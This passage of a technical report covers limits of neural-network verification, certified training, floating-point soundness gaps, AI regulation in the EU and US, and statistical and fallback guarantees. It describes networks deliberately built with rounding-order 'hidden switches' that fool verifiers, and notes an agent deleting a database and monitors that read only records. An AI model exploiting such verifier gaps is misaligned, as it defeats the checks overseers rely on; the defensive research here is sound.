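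The medical assumptions matter more. The proof covers a simplified body with a single compartment and known rates of absorption and elimination. If a patient's kidneys clear the drug more slowly than assumed, the guarantee doesn't apply. The total in the theorem as written includes only the doses that the controller gives, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

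The network learned from synthetic data, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A controller could satisfy the proved property and still treat infections poorly, for example by giving almost no vancomycin.

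## Robust networks that a given method cannot prove robust

The quick bounds that verification tools start with can fail to prove something true. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value. Consider the function

f(x) = ρ(x + 1) − ρ(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Both neurons are active there, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. In interval arithmetic, the first neuron's output lies between 1 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. The method subtracts these ranges as if the two outputs could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. The lowest difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2, so the result is [0, 2], which doesn't prove that f(x) is above 0.5. The network ρ(0·x + 1) has the same output for all these x, and its interval is exactly [1, 1].

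Cutting the input range into pieces helps. On a piece of width w, the interval for f is [1 − w, 1 + w], so three equal pieces are enough to prove f(x) > 0.5. But cutting each of n inputs into three gives 3ⁿ boxes to check. Starting with a network like the second one would be better, if such networks exist for harder tasks and somebody can find them.

### Existence without a practical construction

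They do exist. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved an interval version of the universal approximation theorem. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network N such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for every box B in the region. Here l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B, and N♯(B) is the interval that the method computes for N.

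The proof cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice from bumps on a grid. A cap on each network's output keeps its output interval within the slice, however imprecise the intervals inside the network are. For any box, most slices are completely full or empty, and the intervals for these are exact. At most two slices at each end of the range are uncertain, so the error is at most δ.

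If an exact verifier can prove a trained network stable, there is another network, about as accurate, that interval arithmetic can prove stable. Baader and colleagues point out that they give no method for training such a network. Their construction is impractical because it uses a grid, and with ten cells per pixel the grid for a 784-pixel MNIST image has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use and showed that no efficient construction works in general unless P = NP. They studied the simpler task of finding both ends of a network's output range to within δ, when its inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. This task is NP-hard for every δ below ½. For larger δ, and for ½ itself, the answer "from ½ to ½" is always accurate enough.

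The proof again turns a logic puzzle into a network. The network's highest output is above ½ + δ if the puzzle has a solution and at most ½ − δ if it has none. If there is no solution, the network is perfectly stable as a classifier with threshold ½. Anyone who could efficiently convert any network into an equivalent one with tight intervals could tell whether the puzzle has a solution from a single interval calculation on the new network. This rules out an efficient converter that works for every network, but not a training method that produces provably robust networks for ordinary data.

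### Three points on a line

Interval arithmetic cannot prove some robustness properties for any ReLU network, even though networks with those properties exist. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place points at −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1, and take the sign of the output as the predicted class. A small network can correctly classify every input less than 1 away from any of these points. But there is no ReLU network for which interval arithmetic can prove this for every distance below 1.

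Such a network's output would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at two points, then for some smaller range strictly between them, the computed interval contains that output. The interval for some range inside (−1, 1) therefore contains 0, and the proof fails there.

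This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, because for any single distance below 1, such as 0.99, some network passes. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the low provable accuracy seen in practice, but that is doubtful, because benchmarks test one fixed distance. The argument also assumes that a network's output is continuous, but the output of a floating-point program can jump from one representable number to the next without passing through 0. According to *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), for every robust classifier of floating-point inputs, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with intervals.

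For networks with one hidden layer, interval arithmetic can fail even when robustness is required at only one distance, α. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels. Once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = ½), interval arithmetic can't prove that any such network correctly classifies all inputs within α of each point. This holds for any number of neurons, even though robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points.

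### Tighter bounds

Interval arithmetic discards all information about how quantities depend on each other. Convex relaxations keep some of it. In the triangle relaxation, if the input t of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y can be anywhere in the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The relaxation is exact for a neuron that is always active, so it gives f(x) = 1 at once in the opening example.

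Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, compared the common relaxations. With one input, the triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for suitable networks that compute |x| or any other convex function made of straight pieces, which intervals cannot do. With two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x, y). The usual network is y + ρ(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle gives 1.5. No relaxation is needed to find the true maximum, because the function never decreases in either input and is therefore largest at (1, 1).

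Treating several neurons together gives tighter bounds, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the best possible treatment of whole layers isn't always exact. In their example, the first part of a network can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every point the first part can produce. Any convex region that contains both (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains the midpoint, where the value is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a positive lower bound. In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large.

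One can recover exact bounds by cutting the input region into suitable pieces, or by rewriting the network with additional ReLUs that leave its function unchanged. The rewriting needs only polynomially many additional ReLUs. Since exact verification is NP-hard, the difficulty must lie in finding the new network or computing its bounds.

### Putting the bounds into the cost

*Certified training* searches for networks that are easy to prove stable. For each training example, the algorithm passes the whole box of allowed changes through the network as intervals, which gives a range of possible scores for each class. It then computes the usual loss from the lower end of the correct class's range and the upper end of every other class's range. This gives an upper limit on the loss under the worst allowed change. Adversarial training uses the loss at whatever change an attack finds, which is a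 lower limit.

The two networks from the opening example have the same ordinary loss. But if the correct output is 1, f has a higher interval loss because its lower bound is 0, so training favours the constant network.

Training on intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix the two limits:

cost = (1 − α)·(cost under attack) + α·(cost from intervals).

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma replace the first part with a comparison to a teacher, a network of the same architecture already trained adversarially. On TinyImageNet, they varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α decreased, the network became more accurate on unaltered images, while the share of images with a proof rose at first and then fell sharply.

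The loosest bounds work best during training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make them easier to optimise. An exact verifier then uses tighter bounds to check the finished network.

The table gives the results of Melis and colleagues. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a robustness certificate.

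| Images and largest change per value | Teacher: correct | Teacher: correct under attack | Certified training: correct | Certified training: correct under attack | Certified training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

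Training without any defence exceeds 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, a user who wants proofs therefore loses more than 40 points of accuracy and gets a proof for about a third of the images. Accuracy under attack and proved accuracy differ there by less than one point, so the network, rather than the verifier, now limits the result. The network is either wrong or truly unstable on nearly all the images without a proof.

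For the teachers, the verifier limits how much can be proved. Melis and colleagues report provable accuracies of about zero, but they tried only ten images per teacher. De Palma checked 500 images for each of his own teachers. On CIFAR-10, he got proofs for 1.2 percent of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, he got proofs for 17.4 percent.

Other networks have higher figures in some rows. One of the networks that the 2026 verification competition tested separately did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, SortNet, a design without ReLUs whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, reaches 40.4 percent proved and 54.8 percent correct. Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little. De Palma trained each network six times, and the 95 percent confidence interval for his method's average at 8/255 was plus or minus half a point. His method reached 64.6 percent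 at 2/255 in his own experiments but only 59.8 percent when Melis and colleagues ran it with their teacher and settings.

Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best result was 32.0 percent of inputs proved robust, with 49.5 percent classified correctly. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations for changes of this size. The interval approximation theorem implies that large enough ReLU networks have no such limit if a robust classifier exists, so any real limitation must come from the size of the networks or how they are trained.

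### A certificate for the training itself

Another kind of certificate concerns how well training has minimised the loss. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) proposes a set of procedures, fixed in advance, for seeking a better network of the same kind for the same data. If a trained network has loss J and one of these challengers produces a network with a lower loss B, then J is at least J − B above the lowest possible loss. Anyone can confirm this by running the challenger.

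If no challenger wins, the trained network has passed only that set of tests. To conclude that it is close to the best possible, we also need "coverage", a separate argument that the tests would have exposed any large shortfall. Yeganegi and colleagues show how to compute coverage in some cases with a squared-error loss. In one test with a known optimum, their bounds on the shortfall were within a factor of about three of the true value. They also construct a ReLU example in which the last layer is optimal for the layers before it infinitely many times during training, yet training converges to a network that isn't the best.

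Passing these tests does not certify robustness. Classifiers A and B from the beginning both have cost 0, so both would pass every test, although only B is stable. The method would be more informative with an interval cost, because a winning challenger would then show that training had missed a network with better bounds.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program rounds the result of each operation. In single precision, a common format with 24 significant binary digits, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The function f from the opening example equals 1 for every real x ≥ 0, but because of this rounding the program outputs 0 at x = 2²⁴. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that f(x) > 0.5 for all real x ≥ 0 even though the program violates that bound.

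Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, an exact verifier. For some images, MIPVerify reported that no allowed change could alter the predicted class. But because of rounding errors, the network running in PyTorch, a standard software library, misclassified a version of the image changed within the allowed limits. They tested five ways of computing the same layers on ordinary processors and graphics chips, each with its own rounding errors. The failures occurred where the proof held only by a tiny margin, so they are weak evidence about images with a larger margin.

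The difference can be large in a maliciously designed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the operations, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs correctly. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A network can use such a sum as a hidden switch, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. A more precise verifier doesn't help, because it only approximates the real-number function more closely. Even careful interval arithmetic gives [1, 1] for the second order, which excludes the 0 produced by the first. This matters most to someone who relies on a proof before accepting a network from an untrusted supplier.

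One remedy is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. If a program adds n numbers in double precision, in any order, and rounds each result to the nearest available number, the error is at most about (n − 1)·2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. This limit is tiny for ordinary layers with moderate values. For the three numbers in the hidden switch it is about 4, so a verifier that used it would not issue a proof. Jia and Rinard note that some tools already track rounding for simple sums, but faster ways of computing image layers need further study.

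Another option is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes writing the network in C so that a software verification tool can account for every rounding step. ONNX, the common exchange format for networks, leaves out too many of the details needed for this. The proof then covers only that implementation, so the operator must run the same one. Libraries that always perform operations in the same order make this possible, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they are slower and take more engineering effort. Networks that use only integers avoid the problem of order, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit the available storage.

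## What laws and technical standards ask for

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, rather than the high level that the European Commission had outlined in 2021. Companies can comply with the Act, and with the American state laws on the largest models, without a robustness certificate. Aviation guidance comes closer to requiring one.

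### An appropriate level

Article 15 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first group covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The second group covers products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, and safety components of those products. Software that reconstructs MRI scans or chooses antibiotic doses would normally belong to the second group.

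Article 15 of the EU AI Act splits what machine-learning researchers call robustness into two parts. Paragraph 4 covers accidents and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. A fragile network could therefore be acceptable inside a system that switches to something simpler when its sensors disagree. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and treats them as a cybersecurity issue. It names adversarial examples but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms with the technical ones.

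Paragraph 5 does not require high-risk systems to withstand every attack, although one sentence lacks the qualifier "as possible": the systems "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. The next sentence requires only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the measures listed after it include detecting attacks and responding to them, which would be unnecessary if systems had to withstand them all.

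Article 8 of the Act also takes account of the state of the art. Article 9 allows some remaining risk and requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so a measured error rate can count as evidence. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness for which the provider has tested the system. None of these articles sets a numerical threshold, so a provider has to decide whether, for instance, 74 percent accuracy under attack is appropriate for its product, and defend that choice.

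### When the requirement applies

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The recitals list late technical standards as one reason for the change.

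If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. A fragile classifier first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15, but it added to the AI Act a rule that was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Adversarial examples appear only in that part, so a company may be able to address them by complying with a law that was not written specifically for neural networks.

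In many cases no outsider will check the result. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the new regulation provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of the other listed systems assess their own systems. Regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which may involve an outside body.

### The missing standard on robustness

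European product laws usually leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the requirement unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Following a standard is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, but a company that interprets the law on its own doesn't get this presumption.

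The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. When the Commission revised its request, it described the subject as "technically complex and novel".

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is now available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard supporting the Act, and Digital Policy Alert records that it has carried the presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it closely and still produce an unstable network.

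Work on robustness is much less advanced. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listed a single project on accuracy and robustness, as Part 2 of a planned standard, EN 18229. The two subjects now have separate parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a Part 4 on accuracy, and DIN lists Part 5, on robustness, as a project that began on 4 August 2026 and has no draft listed. Some material from the joint project will probably carry over, but Part 5 began only 16 months before Article 15 starts to apply. Another draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already published a guide to robustness, but it is not legally binding.

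A general standard may leave much undecided even once it is available. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. One has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes, and both depend on the use, the data and the model. The planned standards cover all sectors and, according to the paper, lack this detail.

A standard that requires "robustness" without specifying how to measure it would let a provider pick whichever measure favours its product. The Lipschitz constant and the average distance to the decision boundary, for example, can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, as in the earlier example of a row of points with alternating labels.

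### Rules for the largest models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as large language models, separately from high-risk systems, so size alone does not make a model a high-risk system. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Adversarial testing here means searching for harmful behaviour, usually by having people or programs try many prompts.

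These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that spells them out, though the European Parliament notes that following the Code creates no presumption of conformity. One commitment in the Code is to define who inside a company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The company must describe these roles in its safety framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements apply to the organisation and do not cover how a model responds to a given input.

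The strictest wording in the amended Act concerns image generators. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. Under the recitals of the European Union's regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, although "reliably prevent" could literally mean a guarantee for every prompt. The recitals also require providers to correct failures that users report, so the legislators expected some failures.

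In the United States, the most specific rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

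California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The state could therefore enforce a promise in that framework that a model would never produce a certain output. But the law doesn't require such a promise, and the threat of a fine gives developers a reason not to make it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, but with a deadline of only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

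None of the three statutes sets a maximum error rate or requires a mathematical guarantee. Audits make a company's account more credible, because an outsider can check whether the company ran the tests it described and acted on the results. Audits can't establish that a model behaves well on untried prompts, and today's verification tools are far from able to do so for a large language model.

### Medical devices

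American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a new type of medical device is safe and effective, and allows many other devices onto the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. For devices that contain AI, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends testing on data kept separate from the training data, reporting results with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients, and planning how to monitor performance after release. It also lists inputs crafted to fool a model as a security threat to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers usually follow it or explain why they haven't.

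This evidence consists mainly of measured error rates. If a device detects a disease in 95 of 100 patients who have it, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 89 to 98 percent. The interval applies only to patients like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a scan that someone has altered on purpose or one with an unusual artefact.

The FDA can also approve certain changes in advance, such as retraining on new data, if the manufacturer specifies the changes and the tests each new version must pass. In effect, the agency then approves both the first network and a procedure for producing later ones.

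In Europe, AI in medical devices will have to meet Article 15 from August 2028, unless the Commission decides that device law already gives equal protection on a particular point. The Commission must specify any such exceptions by August 2027.

### Aircraft

Aviation has some of the most demanding safety targets. Under European rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that would cause a crash must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't establish this, because 95 percent confidence would require about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely on redundant parts and on analysis. For software, authorities ask for a development process whose strictness depends on how bad a failure would be, and engineers don't calculate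 a failure probability.

In conventional software, this process traces each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for an individual weight in a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed "learning assurance", which adds checks on the data, the training and the trained model. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and to verify that the trained model is stable throughout that domain. (EASA uses "stability" for small changes under normal conditions and "robustness" for behaviour under adverse ones.)

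This is close to asking for a property of every input, and EASA considers formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) one way to provide the evidence. The industry standard DO-333 already lets manufacturers of conventional aviation software replace some tests with proofs. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Suitable properties to prove include that small measurement errors change the estimate only slightly, and that signs of greater wear never increase it. Such a network has a modest number of numerical inputs with known physical meanings. Even describing the domain precisely is much harder for camera images of a runway.

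The AI Act leaves aviation mostly to its own rules. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to AI in aircraft, but under the Omnibus the Commission must take it into account when writing detailed aviation rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications.

### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods for checking properties such as stability over a stated region and reachability (whether a network can enter a given set of states). The user chooses the region, the property and the method of proof.

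Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, these methods can explore the possible inputs widely and supplement any other kind of assessment. They estimate how often a network fails, so they can miss rare failures.

The series describes a method but does not set a minimum result for passing. A company could apply Part 2 correctly to a region so small that the resulting proof has no practical value. The series also does not currently create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though a provider can use it to support its own case that a system is robust enough.

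### What each rule requires a company to show

| Rule | A property of every input | A measured error rate | A documented process | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes, at a level the provider must justify | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | No | Tests, but no set rate | Yes | Yes, with incident reports |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Yes, published, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Incident reports |
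| FDA draft guidance | No | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
| EASA guidance | Stability throughout the domain, by proof or other means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 2 | Yes, in a region the user chooses | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 3 (draft) | No | Yes | No | No |

Proofs and measured error rates apply to one version of a network, so a company that retrains it has to produce them again. A documented process and a monitoring plan can stay in place from one version to the next, which makes them convenient for regulating models that developers update every few months, though they are weaker evidence about any particular version.

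## Which guarantees the theorems rule out and which they leave

In the introduction to their 2021 paper on classifiers, Bastounis and colleagues wrote that current AI techniques "may be illegal in certain key sectors" because they lack robustness. The remark follows a quotation from the European Commission's outline of its AI law. It is based on the instability that researchers had observed in trained networks, and the paper's theorems do not prove it.

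### From the theorems to the law

An argument that the theorems make robust AI impossible to certify would need four steps:

1. The law allows a high-risk AI system only if it is robust and accurate.
2. No training algorithm reliably produces robust and accurate networks.
3. Therefore, nobody can show that a particular network is robust and accurate.
4. Therefore, no authority can lawfully approve one.

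The claim about the law was plausible in 2021, but it is too strong for the final AI Act, which requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness.

The claim about training algorithms is true only for certain classes of data and under certain conditions. Theorem 2.2 requires an architecture that stays the same as the data grow, and Theorem 3.4 also requires inexact data. Bastounis and colleagues write that Theorem 2.2 "does not imply that the instability problem in classification cannot be resolved" and conclude only that the methodology has to change.

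Even if both claims were true without qualification, it might still be possible to show that a particular network is robust and accurate. Theorem 3.4 shows that every algorithm fails on some data set, but not necessarily on the one a company used. Theorem 2.2 covers every network of a given size, but only for special data, and a company can check whether its own network has the same problem.

Checking also makes unreliable training usable. Suppose one training run in ten produces a network that passes a check of its stability and of its accuracy on stored examples. After 44 runs, a company has a 99 percent chance of having at least one such network. If no network ever passes, the company has nothing to sell, but it also puts no fragile product on the market. The theorems rule out a method that succeeds on every data set, and a regulator can do without one. (The earlier result that no algorithm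 can always tell whether a solver has succeeded concerns inexact data, so it doesn't apply to this check.)

A stricter law could still make current techniques illegal. If it required a photo classifier to have robustness certificates for 90 percent of images against perturbations of up to 8/255, no network described in the earlier sections would qualify, since the best has them for about 40 percent of CIFAR-10 images. This is a limit of today's networks that better training might overcome.

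### Five guarantees a regulator might demand

| Guarantee | Do the theorems rule it out? | Evidence that could meet it | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training method always yields a stable and accurate network | Yes, for some classes of data | A proof for a narrower class, as for FIRENETs | Data outside that class |
| This network is stable in a stated region | No, but checking can take too long | A robustness certificate | Inputs outside the region, and answers that are stable but wrong |
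| Its error rate on a stated population is below a bound | No | Independent random tests | Adversaries and other populations |
| It abstains exactly when it would be wrong | Yes, for some tasks | For a weaker version, the error rate among its answers and its share of refusals | Wrong answers it still gives, and the cases it refuses |
| A fallback limits the harm | No | Proofs or tests of the fallback and of the switch to it | Faulty sensors, and tasks with no safe fallback |

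A guarantee about the training method matters most for a product that keeps learning after it is sold. If nobody checks each new version before it is used, confidence in the product depends entirely on the method. A regulator can avoid relying on the method by requiring each new version to pass tests before it is used.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests, with the test cases drawn at random from the population on which it will work. If its failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent for p = 0.1 percent and lower for any higher failure rate. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.1 percent. A single failure would have raised this bound to about 0.16 percent. For n tests without a failure, the bound at the same confidence level is about 3/n.

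The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 cases are scans of only 100 patients, and each patient's scans all succeed or fail together, they count as only 100 tests and the bound is about 3 percent. Selective reporting also invalidates the result. If a company tests 20 versions that each fail 0.1 percent of the time, using new cases for each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version passes without a failure.

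The bound doesn't hold against an adversary, because an adversary doesn't choose inputs at random. The shortcut x₂/δ, for example, never fails on its row of points, so it passes any number of random tests there, but a single small perturbation makes it fail. An attacker may not need to know about such a weakness. A system that fails on one random input in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but someone who tries 50,000 random inputs has a more than 99 percent chance of finding a failure, which they can then reuse. A company can instead run a particular attack on each of 3,000 random inputs. The same arithmetic then bounds how often that attack succeeds, but not how often a better one would.

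The bound can also fail when the population changes. Suppose one scan in a hundred comes from an unusual scanner, and the system fails on 2 percent of those scans and no others. It fails on 0.02 percent of all scans and has a 55 percent chance of passing the 3,000 tests. In a hospital that uses only the unusual scanner, the failure rate is 2 percent, or 20 times the bound. About 30 of the 3,000 tests would have used scans from that scanner, and 30 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. A regulator who knows which groups matter can ask for enough tests in each.

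### Refusing to answer

For some tasks, including image reconstruction and questions about arbitrary programs, no algorithm can refuse exactly the inputs it would get wrong. But a system may be able to avoid many errors if it also refuses some inputs it would get right.

One rule is to have the system answer only if a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same for all changes of up to ε to the input it received. Suppose the network would classify an image correctly, and an attacker changes the image by at most ε. If the verifier finds a proof for the altered image, the original lies in the region that the proof covers, so the network puts both images in the same, correct class. The attacker can therefore make the system refuse to answer, but cannot make it answer incorrectly. The system may still give wrong answers for images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

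Under this rule, the CIFAR-10 network tested at 8/255 in the 2026 verification runs would give correct answers for only about 36 percent of unaltered images, and it could not give an answer until the verifier finished.

A system that refuses everything never makes an error, so a regulator needs to know both the error rate among its answers and the share of refusals. The arithmetic for 3,000 tests counts only answered cases, so testing a system that refuses a fifth of the time takes about 3,750 cases.

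### Fallbacks and checks during operation

A fallback can limit harm even if nobody can verify the network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, and a simple one that can bring the system back to safety. Before each step, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system back afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over.

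Suppose a network drives a vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 40 metres. If the vehicle can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared, then in a tenth of a second the network could drive it 2 metres further and raise its speed to 20.3 metres per second, from which stopping takes 41.2 metres. The monitor therefore has to brake as soon as less than about 43 metres of clear road remain.

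This guarantee holds whatever the network does, but it requires working brakes, an obstacle that doesn't move and a correct measurement of the free distance. If another neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the guarantee depends on that network's stability. Some tasks also have no harmless fallback. Stopping an antibiotic can endanger a patient, and nobody can undo the effect of a false statement that a user has already acted on.

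For an AI agent that carries out a long series of actions, the fallback may be a person who checks its work. Li and colleagues calculate how often the person should check. Suppose each action has at least a 95 percent chance of being correct if all earlier ones were. The chance that all actions are correct is then at least 51 percent for 13 actions, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 49 percent for 14. To guarantee at least a 50 percent chance, there can be at most 13 actions between checks.

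For a task of 100 actions, with checks that repair 99 percent of errors, the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 percent. A single check at the end has a risk of about 1 percent, because fewer checks can fail. But it would come too late if the agent had already deleted a database. The calculation also assumes that a check is as reliable after 100 actions as after 13, which is doubtful for a human reviewer.

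Checks also need the right information. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave the same record but only one served its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. In their example, someone who reads only a scientific paper can't tell whether a work it cites exists.

### Does transparency require computability?

Some legal demands concern how a system reached its decision. In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) discuss "algorithmic transparency", the requirement that legislators, operators, users and the people affected can see which factors determined an algorithm's decision. They argue that accountability and a right to an explanation both depend on it, and they propose a mathematical condition that every transparent system must meet.

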